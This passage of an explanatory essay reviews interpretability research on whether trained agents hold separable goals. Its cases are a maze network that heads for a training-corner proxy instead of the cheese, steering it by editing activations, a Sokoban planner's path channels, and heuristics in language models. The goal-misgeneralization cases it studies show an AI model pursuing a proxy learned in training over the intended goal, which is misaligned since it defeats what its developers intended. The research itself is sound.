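Early training matters, since leaving it out makes the predictions much worse. The order of training matters far less than the striking individual cases suggest. The method also made predictions for agents with two training stages after being fitted only to agents with one. Its loss on the two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order.

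Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance. They also tested only one kind of network and one training algorithm.

### What the common scale supports

We would expect one score per object to predict this many choices if the agent had a fixed utility function. If its preference for an object had depended heavily on the other object in the pair, the scores would have predicted its choices on the held-out pairs much less accurately. To that extent, the study supports the separable picture's prediction that an agent's preferences stay consistent across contexts.

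The scores are roughly sums of attractions to colours and shapes, which built up over the agent's training and partly persisted after it. This makes them look less like a goal that training installed as a unit and closer to the entangled picture. It also supports the shard theorists' claim that researchers can learn to predict how rewards shape an agent's goals. However, the best fit with one score per object is better than the best fit with one value per feature, so some combinations of features are worth more or less than the sum of their parts.

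Both descriptions can be true, since the contributions of many heuristics add up to one utility function if their weights stay constant. The study suggests that the weights didn't vary much with the choice of objects. The researchers didn't look for a part of the network that stores the total, or try to change one, so the study can't show whether one exists. The ten numbers in their model summarise behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside the agents.

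The study doesn't report how the agent's choices vary with distance and position, which would be a stronger test of whether the weights depend on context. The researchers placed the agent and both objects at random and pooled the 100 mazes for each pair. Suppose an agent reaches the cross in 90 per cent of mazes where it starts close by and in 30 per cent of the others. If the two cases are equally common, its pooled rate is 60 per cent, the same as for an agent that reaches the cross 60 per cent of the time at any distance. A single score would fit both agents' pooled rates equally well. A test would also have to vary straight-line distance separately from the number of steps, because a planner that discounts future rewards would also favour objects fewer steps away.

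## The maze agent: one goal, two goals or many influences

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Alex Turner and several colleagues ran something close to that test on a cheese-maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They recorded what the network did in thousands of mazes, then changed some of its internal numbers while it ran. They published the results first as a post and later as a paper, both called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

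Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on this game. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. The team mainly studied the fifth. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the network sees the whole maze at every step but has no memory. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. By the end of training the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode, so too little training can't explain what it did later.

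### What people expected

Before publishing any results, TurnTrout asked readers to assign probabilities to three possibilities. The network might have a single objective that it plans over, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder. The answers varied a lot. One reader gave the options 10, 60 and 30 per cent, and another gave them 10, 20 and 70. A third, who had studied a network from a related game, put 80 per cent on the single objective.

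Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioural experiment to test whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice when the number of steps is held fixed. Shard theory suggested it would. One reader who answered a more detailed version of the questionnaire gave this effect a 70 per cent chance.

The team members also recorded their own predictions and promised to publish them in a retrospective. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), the index of the series, lists four posts, none of which is that retrospective. Outsiders can therefore score the readers' forecasts, but they have to rely on the team's own account of what it predicted and how confidently.

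### Which way the mouse turns

The informative mazes have a fork, which the team calls the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The team ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The network, usually cited as an example of goal misgeneralization, thus reached the intended goal most of the time, even in mazes where the two routes separated.

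The team then tried to predict the outcome in each maze with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no result. Three distances gave stable results:

- x₁, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- x₂, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- x₃, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

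The fitted formula is

chance of cheese = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.355 − 1.405x₁ − 0.577x₂ − 0.516x₃)).

The fitted model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse picks its moves partly at random.

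The coefficients make no sense if the distances are plain counts of squares. The formula would then give the mouse at most a three-in-a-million chance of reaching cheese ten squares from the corner. They do make sense if the distances are standardised, meaning that each is expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. If standardised distances follow a rough bell curve, the formula implies that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71 per cent of mazes overall, which is what happened. On that reading, the coefficients translate into these probabilities:

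| Maze | Chance that the mouse gets the cheese |
|---|---|
| All three distances average | 79% |
| Cheese one standard deviation nearer the corner | 94% |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | 49% |
| Steps to the cheese one standard deviation higher | 69% |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese one standard deviation higher | 70% |
| Both distances to the cheese one standard deviation higher | 57% |
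| All three distances one standard deviation higher | 24% |

The table shows roughly how large the effects are, but the team warns against relying on the coefficients' exact sizes and puts more weight on their signs and on how stable the signs stayed when it refitted the model.

The figures in the original post, also called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, come from a different analysis, which used four features and predicted 83.3 per cent of outcomes, against 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient had the opposite sign from what the team expected, suggesting that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from that region. The team suspected a statistical artefact, and a more careful analysis supported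 this, so the paper uses only the other three features.

The accuracy of these predictions can't by itself show that the mouse pursues different goals in different contexts, although the paper presents it as evidence of this. The planning mouse, with its fixed values for the cheese and the corner, would also be very predictable from distances. To distinguish the two explanations, we need to know which distances predict the choice.

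### One fixed utility function?

A simple discounting planner should be less likely to take the cheese when the path to it is longer, and the real mouse behaves this way. The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path while keeping every straight-line distance the same. This reliably lowered the probability that the mouse's first move at the fork was towards the cheese. The first move is a better measure than whether the mouse reaches the cheese, because a mouse that moves partly at random is less likely to complete a long route whatever its goal.

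The effect of the corner is harder to explain with this planner. If the cheese is nearer the corner but the same number of steps from the fork, the fork is usually nearer the corner too, which raises the corner's discounted value. The planner should therefore take the cheese *less* often, if there is any effect, but the mouse takes it much more often. In one maze from the original post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

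Shard theory readily explains why the mouse is more likely to fetch cheese near the corner, since that cheese resembles the cheese that earned rewards in training. But a utility function the team proposed might explain it as well. In this model, the mouse receives value on every turn, with more value the closer it is to the corner and a fixed bonus for being on the same square as the cheese. It discounts future value and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. The mouse therefore expects to lose little value by fetching cheese near the corner. Fetching cheese elsewhere delays its arrival in the valuable part of the maze, which loses a lot of value if the discounting is mild. The team doubted that models of this kind would fit the data in detail, but thought they were worth testing fairly.

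This rival accounts for the two effects the team was most confident about. But like the simple planner, it gives no obvious role to the straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese. If that distance changes the mouse's choice with everything else held fixed, both the simple planner and the team's alternative are wrong, and any utility function that fits would need a rather strange mixture of distances. The effect of straight-line distance, which Turner had predicted, makes the strongest case for context-bound heuristics.

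### The weakest of the three results

The evidence for this effect is also the weakest. The number of steps and the straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression. The next table shows how well the team could predict the mouse's choice with different combinations of the three distances.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
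| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| Both distances from fork to cheese, without the corner | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Either measure of distance from the fork to the cheese, straight-line distance or number of steps, predicts the agent's behavior almost as well as both together. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy. Nearly all the other results held up in the second batch, and the team could not explain the exception. The paper reports that its conclusions held on a second dataset without mentioning the exception, though it does say that the team is more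 cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

The results were similar when the team fitted the same formula to 13 of the other networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the fork was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Hand-edited mazes might have resolved the uncertainty about straight-line distance, but it is hard to change that distance without changing the other distances, and the team described its few attempts as suggestive at best.

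The one result that would have clearly favoured the entangled picture therefore remains uncertain. The signs of the coefficients suggest a real effect, since chance alone would not often produce nine negatives and only one positive. But if the mouse strongly followed straight-line distance, as the habit-driven mouse does, the effect would probably have been clearer in 5,239 mazes.

### More than two goals?

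The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated any other behaviour as an exception, which it later decided was a mistake. In some mazes the mouse settles well below the top-right region without reaching the cheese or the corner, so these two goals are an incomplete list of what the network learned.

A later experiment with the same network supports this. It used a maze with no walls and no cheese, where a mouse with a clear corner goal should head for the corner from every square. The mouse preferred the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its moves had no consistent direction. Adding cheese changed its moves near the cheese but mostly not on distant squares. Mazes without walls are very unlike anything in training, so this could be a capability failure, but it resembles what one would expect if "go to the corner"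 were several rules that depend on nearby walls.

The team also tentatively suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. Statistics on forks can't test this, because each maze contributes only one decision. A utility function with unusual terms could produce the same choices at forks as a set of competing habits. The two would differ only in what the mouse did on the squares before and after the fork.

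### Changing one number out of 32,768

The team then examined the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next as the network processes an image. About halfway through, one layer produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Each grid is called a channel and roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team eventually found eleven channels that tracked the cheese in this way.

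A channel can track something without affecting what the network does, so the team tested whether these eleven had an effect. It ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should not change the mouse's behavior when both mazes have cheese in the same place. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if its cheese were where it is in the other maze.

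Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with cheese somewhere else changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. Using activations from a maze with cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but the 11 per cent suggests they also carry something else. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the cheese location was random and by 0.88 per cent when it was the same. Turner had expected a larger gap. Eleven other channels, picked at random, produced changes of 0.54 and 0.60 per cent.

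The team then set a single activation in channel 55, at a chosen point on the grid, to a large positive value (+5.5). The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The team had not retrained the network or edited the other 32,767 activations in that layer.

The method works well in some places and badly in others. To measure how well it works, the team removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at every open square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. On 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when it edited all eleven channels. At a probability of 0.65 per correct move, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move or pause only about once in 74 attempts.

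Redirection also gets harder as the target moves away from the route between the bottom-left and top-right corners, according to the summary of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Asked by a reader about the other two corners, Turner guessed that editing eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

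Another set of edits changed how strongly the mouse responded to the cheese and the corner. The team recorded the activations with and without the cheese in the maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it usually went on towards the top right. The team also made a "top-right vector" from a pair of mazes, one altered so that its open squares reached farther up. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. The two edits didn't interfere with each other when the team applied both at once.

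Each vector changed the mouse's behavior in only one direction, though. Adding the cheese vector did nothing, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner. The cheese vector also transferred to other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. That would explain why adding it has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese.

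### Did the edits change a goal or a belief?

A commenter on the original post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. In the planner's formula, such a channel would belong to the world model P rather than the utility function U. Similarly, convincing a hungry person that the sandwiches are in the next room will send them there without changing what they want.

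Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a location that normally tracks the cheese, and that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motivations by themselves. Grietzer added that the different channels seem to start slightly different computations, each favouring going to the cheese under somewhat different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler operations but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent, whose plans might depend on those beliefs in complicated ways.

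The objection matters because the separable picture's prediction is about replacing a stored goal. Moving the apparent position of the cheese doesn't replace the goal, and a mouse with a fixed cheese goal would respond to the move just as well as a mouse with a cheese habit. Replacing the goal would mean making the mouse seek a different kind of thing, such as a blue square it had always ignored, wherever that thing was. The team didn't try this.

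Even so, partial redirection counts against the cleanest version of the separable picture, in which the network has one general route-finder with one place to enter a destination. If that were right, entering a new destination should have worked about equally well all over the maze. It didn't, and several channels and some undiscovered mechanisms all contributed. Partial redirection is weaker evidence against a planner that also values the corner. Such a planner would ignore cheese that was too far out of its way, whether real or only apparent, and the edited mouse did fail in much the same places as the unedited one.

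A person could change one number by hand and the mouse would still find its way through corridors to a new place, so its knowledge of how to get through a maze was at least partly separate from the position of the target. This result also fits poorly with an extreme version of the entangled picture. If the network had used the cheese to work out where the top-right corner was, moving the apparent cheese in only some channels could have wrecked its navigation. The paper calls the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", which seems right as long as "retargetable" means that people can move the target within limits.

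### Following the signal towards the output

The eleven channels are halfway through the network, so they don't show how it turns a cheese position into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a project from July 2023, studied the last convolutional layer, close to the output. Many channels there seem to represent moves such as "go up" or "go right". When the activations in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those in training, the cheese is then almost certainly in that direction. In other mazes where the channel was this active, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but usually away from the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for "right". When it was strongly active in unfamiliar mazes, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, towards the cheese in 33 per cent of cases and towards the corner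 in 65 per cent.

The project's author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. The share of mazes in which it found the cheese rose from 40 to 52 per cent. Removing part of the network had improved its performance on the intended task because that part had been favouring the wrong actions. The author proposed that many such components each push towards an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the stronger total push determines what the mouse does. Turner replied that this was basically shard theory's account of how the network works. The proposal also closely resembles the sum of votes that represents the habit-driven mouse.

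The evidence for the votes is better than the evidence about where they come from. Any network that outputs "up" or "right" will probably have something like "go up" near its final layer, even if it chose the move by planning. The same channel points to the cheese in familiar mazes and to the corner in unfamiliar ones, which shows that both aims use that channel, but an earlier stage could still compare them.

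Other networks may be organised differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to an agent with several objects to collect, and found no channels that specialised in particular targets. The agent instead seems to mark regions of interest with strongly negative activations, which become much more positive as it collects the objects there. Adding the same amount to every activation in one channel still redirected the agent completely, so an agent's target can be easy to change even without a separate channel for each goal.

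### Is this network too simple to matter?

One commenter doubted that the team's statistics revealed much about more capable agents. A larger network with a different design might learn an explicit path-finding method, becoming better at finding cheese and easier to describe as having one goal. The commenter expected that as performance improved, the consequentialist description would come to predict behaviour better than shard theory, and that this would happen at or even below human-level ability.

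Turner disagreed that the network was weak. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, so the network the team studied had far more capacity than the task required. Mini had also trained fresh networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner did accept that this type of network is badly suited to search, the central mechanism in the separable picture. Failing to find a planner in it is therefore little evidence about whether training would produce one in a network better suited to search.

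Another commenter thought the simplicity of the training task was a bigger problem than the size of the network. The first commenter agreed, and predicted that a slightly more varied training set would produce an agent that pursued only the cheese. Suggestions included training with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners, or on 25 fixed squares scattered around the maze, the same number as in the original five-by-five region.

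Results from the existing networks partly support both sides. Networks trained with cheese in the top-right one-by-one or two-by-two region never went after cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares. The commenter guessed that the 15-by-15 network would find the cheese in over 95 per cent of test mazes, and Turner, after looking at Langosco and colleagues' results, congratulated the commenter on the prediction. But Turner had also found runs in which even that network missed the cheese, and remembered it heading up and to the right. More variety clearly weakens the tendency to head for the corner, as a few randomly placed coins weakened a similar tendency in CoinRun, but it may not remove it. Turner thought the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere.

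They came closest to making a bet when discussing DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that trains one network to model the environment, a second to estimate future reward and a third to choose actions. The commenter offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would find the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes, and gave a one in five chance that it would find the cheese in more than 99 per cent. Turner would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second, but still expected something like the cheese vector to work. The commenter also offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment. The exchange ended without a result, and nobody appears to have published one since.

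A high score would have been less decisive than the bet suggests. DreamerV3 uses its model of the environment to train the action-choosing network, which then acts without searching through possible plans. An agent that always found the cheese could have either a stored cheese goal or a cheese habit strong enough to determine its choice at every fork. It would also make fewer mistakes, and mistakes were what allowed the team to see that the cheese and the corner were competing influences. To tell whether the agent had a stored goal, researchers would still have to examine the network's internals and try giving it a different target.

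## What has been found inside networks that plan

The maze network was a poor place to look for a planner, since it had no memory and its design was poorly suited to search. Researchers have had more success with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

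The network has about 1.29 million parameters. Its three layers keep a memory from one step to the next, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure, on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, minus 0.1 for every step.

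One sign of planning is that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7 per cent when it has to wait six steps before its first move, which gives it more time to compute. Without the wait, it often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forced wait removed about 75 per cent of these early circles, and that the network's plan improved faster while it was circling than at comparable moments in other levels.

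This pacing looks just like the mouse stuck between two habits, but it gives the network time to finish its plan. So an agent that turns back without learning anything new is weaker evidence for the entangled picture than it seemed, at least if the agent can compute while it walks.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design using linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a fact from a network's activations. The probes could predict from the activations for a single square which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The predictions for the whole board joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

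To test whether the network uses these routes, they edited its activations in hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan is visible without probes. Like the maze network's cheese-tracking channels, each of this network's 96 memory channels is a grid that corresponds to the board. They labelled 59 of the 96 path channels. A strong activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed down. Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan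 to push two boxes off the same square in different directions at different times.

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of the other channels. The test erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing this memory in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

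The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

1. It detects boxes and targets and activates path channels on the squares next to them.
2. It extends these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. It prunes dead ends. Walls produce negative activations, and the weights that extend routes also carry these back along a failed route, which weakens it and lets another one grow.
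4. It chooses between routes that leave the same square in different directions. Each route suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon takes over.

To test the pruning, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive. The network then kept the failed route and planned to push a box through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit prevented pruning in 85.1 per cent of the cases they examined in long-term channels, and in 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, where negative activations also serve other functions. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and weights.

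### A planner that ignores the length of its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues say this network shows conclusively that agents can be mesa-optimizers, which Hubinger and colleagues define as trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. They treat the path activations as the network's learned values, because the network follows the route with the stronger activations. These values differ from the training reward. Every step subtracted 0.1 from the reward, so a long route should be worth less than a short one, but the path activations don't account for length.

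The network still usually picks the shorter route, because that route is finished sooner. As a simplified example, suppose a route grows by one square at each end every time the network updates its plan. A 7-square route then joins up after 4 updates. A 13-square route would need 7, and by then the shorter route has suppressed it.

To test this explanation, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the 13-square route. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, it chose the short route. A planner that subtracted 0.1 for each step would have chosen the short route both times.

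This evidence comes from one hand-made level, and the researchers had to tamper with the network's memory to reveal the difference. In ordinary levels, the network behaves much as if it valued short routes. Its critic's estimate of future reward probably does track route length, by counting active squares. If so, the network has two conflicting standards, as the CoinRun agent had in its actor and critic.

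Whether "mesa-optimizer" is the right word depends on how strictly we define search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They found no representation of a plan's overall value, and the network did not need more thinking time on levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. The later work found that routes do compete, but through the strength of activations on particular squares. That is close enough to search for the label to be reasonable. The claim that the network explicitly represents an objective is harder to defend, because the researchers found nothing that computes how good a complete plan would be.

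### Why it fails on bigger boards

The last part of the network accepts only 10-by-10 boards. To test the network on boards of other sizes, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small formula that reads the next move from the network's memory and picks the same move as the original about 78 per cent of the time. They then ran the modified network on a public collection of levels.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
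|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Some of this decline may occur because large levels are harder for any player. Zig-zag corridors gave a cleaner test because they are long but simple. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, regardless of how much computation time it had.

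This failure occurs because activations in the path channels weaken as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required very long routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and another level at sizes up to 40 by 40. Larger factors sometimes helped further, but they could also leave the plan stuck on a wrong route.

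On a big board, the unmodified network still starts an internal route at the target, but the route fades before it reaches the box, so the network's behavior alone might suggest that it has no goal. Like KataGo's failure with rings, this is a capability failure in a system that plans, except that here training produced the planning. Multiplying some of the planning weights by a single number let the network plan longer routes without changing its goal.

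### Could someone change its goal alone?

The network's representation of where a box should go looks fairly separable from the machinery that plans the route. The weights that start a route backwards from a target respond to the target's colour. If an engineer made them respond to another kind of tile, the same machinery for extending and pruning routes would presumably lead boxes there. This would test separability directly, and much better than the published edits, which redirect single moves or routes.

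The preference for short routes, by contrast, comes from how fast routes grow, so there is no stored value that someone could change to make the network prefer long ones. Other preferences are built into the planning too. For example, the weights slightly favour some directions over others, which settles ties, and moving the agent by one square can change the chosen plan for no good reason. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another.

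The network's objective is neither fully separable nor fully entangled. The network has a general way of building routes, and its target could probably be swapped, but some of its preferences are inseparable from how it plans. In unfamiliar levels, it would probably keep taking boxes to targets, but its choice between routes is harder to predict from its training reward.

### Arithmetic as a sum of votes

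Arithmetic in language models is a clear example of the opposite kind of mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts to find which parts of the model affect the answer. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, bring the numbers and the operator together. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer, and about 200 per layer (1.5 per cent) are enough to do this well.

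Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to an even first number, a pattern of digits or a remainder after division. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules like these, and call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

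A made-up example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, gets three points. But 168 and 178 get two each, so if the third rule fails to respond to this sum, all three numbers tie.

The real models' errors seem to arise in a similar way. The sums that Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. But the correct answers to those sums had less total support, because some neurons responded too weakly or didn't respond when they should have. The difference was slight, and the researchers measured it on only 50 correct and 50 incorrect sums.

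Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where that rule applied, and usually by less on other sums. The model can often answer correctly without one rule because several others support the same answer. In Pythia, a model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic. They don't appear to have replaced a proper algorithm or to have been developing into one.

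*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concerns a skill rather than a goal, and covers answers that a model gives without written working. Still, it shows that training can produce precise, useful behaviour from many narrow rules, which is the mechanism the entangled picture relies on. Later work has kept this account. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which compares sums written as symbols, text and code, cites evidence that removing the arithmetic neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected. A skill can therefore be internally entangled and still be fairly separate from the rest of the model.

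### Predicting which rule a network will follow

In both cases, researchers explained failures they already knew about. It is harder to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs by looking inside it while it handles familiar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had to accept or reject a string of brackets.

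The training strings fitted two rules equally well. A network could check that there were as many opening as closing brackets, or that the brackets were properly nested. The new strings had equal numbers of each but were badly nested, so the two rules gave different results.

| String | In training? | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
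| `((()` | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)))(` | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `))((` | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |

All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of strings. On the new kinds, 66 networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Many of the deeper networks fell in between, so rule-following was less all-or-nothing than the researchers describe.

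One group of 18 networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They couldn't have been using this rule on the training strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase before settling on the equal-count rule, which supports this explanation. So does the fact that all 18 trained without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters a network doesn't need. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't traced the mechanism that suppresses the rule.

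If they are right, a heuristic can have no visible effect in training and still control the agent's behavior when conditions change. Examining a stored goal or the agent's recent rewards would not have revealed this risk.

A network's internals did help to predict whether it would follow the nesting rule. In some networks, an attention head picked out the positions in a familiar string where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. Of the networks that rejected most of these strings, 32 per cent had no such head.

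Predictions based on a network's depth and training settings were even better, as long as the researchers had already seen how other networks with the same settings behaved. For new combinations of settings, they were barely better than chance. Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, they ranked the two correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for predictions based on the attention heads.

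The attention heads that predict the rule don't always help to carry it out. Flattening the networks' attention so that every position counted equally made some networks worse at rejecting badly nested strings and others better. In the networks that improved, the heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing the heads on those strings would have revealed little about what they do on others.

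This is encouraging for predicting how networks behave, but it counts against simple explanations of their mechanisms. Such prediction also requires many similar networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, which are rarely available for a large AI system.

### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read a map and a plan from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal named in its instructions. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance.

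A small neural network trained to read the model's activations could identify what was in each square of the maze about 70 per cent of the time. The resulting map placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. About 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, and the researchers suggest that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

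That may be true, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. In open space, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to a goal that lies diagonally, so some mistakes would look correct by chance even on a fairly bad map. The model's moves also matched the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

The activations also contained some of the plan. Before the model had written out any reasoning, a decoder predicted all five of the model's next moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, the decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent, but the map became harder to decode from the activations.

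The model also sometimes picked up keys it did not need. It reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way, but when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This resembles the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, though nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in these mazes. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We would expect such a context-bound attraction if learned objectives are entangled, although a planner that wrongly believed the key might be useful would make the same detour.

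Decoding a map from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses the map to choose moves. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choice of moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing one layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the box-movement channels made the network take a chosen alternative move in 86.3 per cent of cases, which is much stronger evidence that its plan guides its actions.

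## How narrow training spreads through a language model's behaviour

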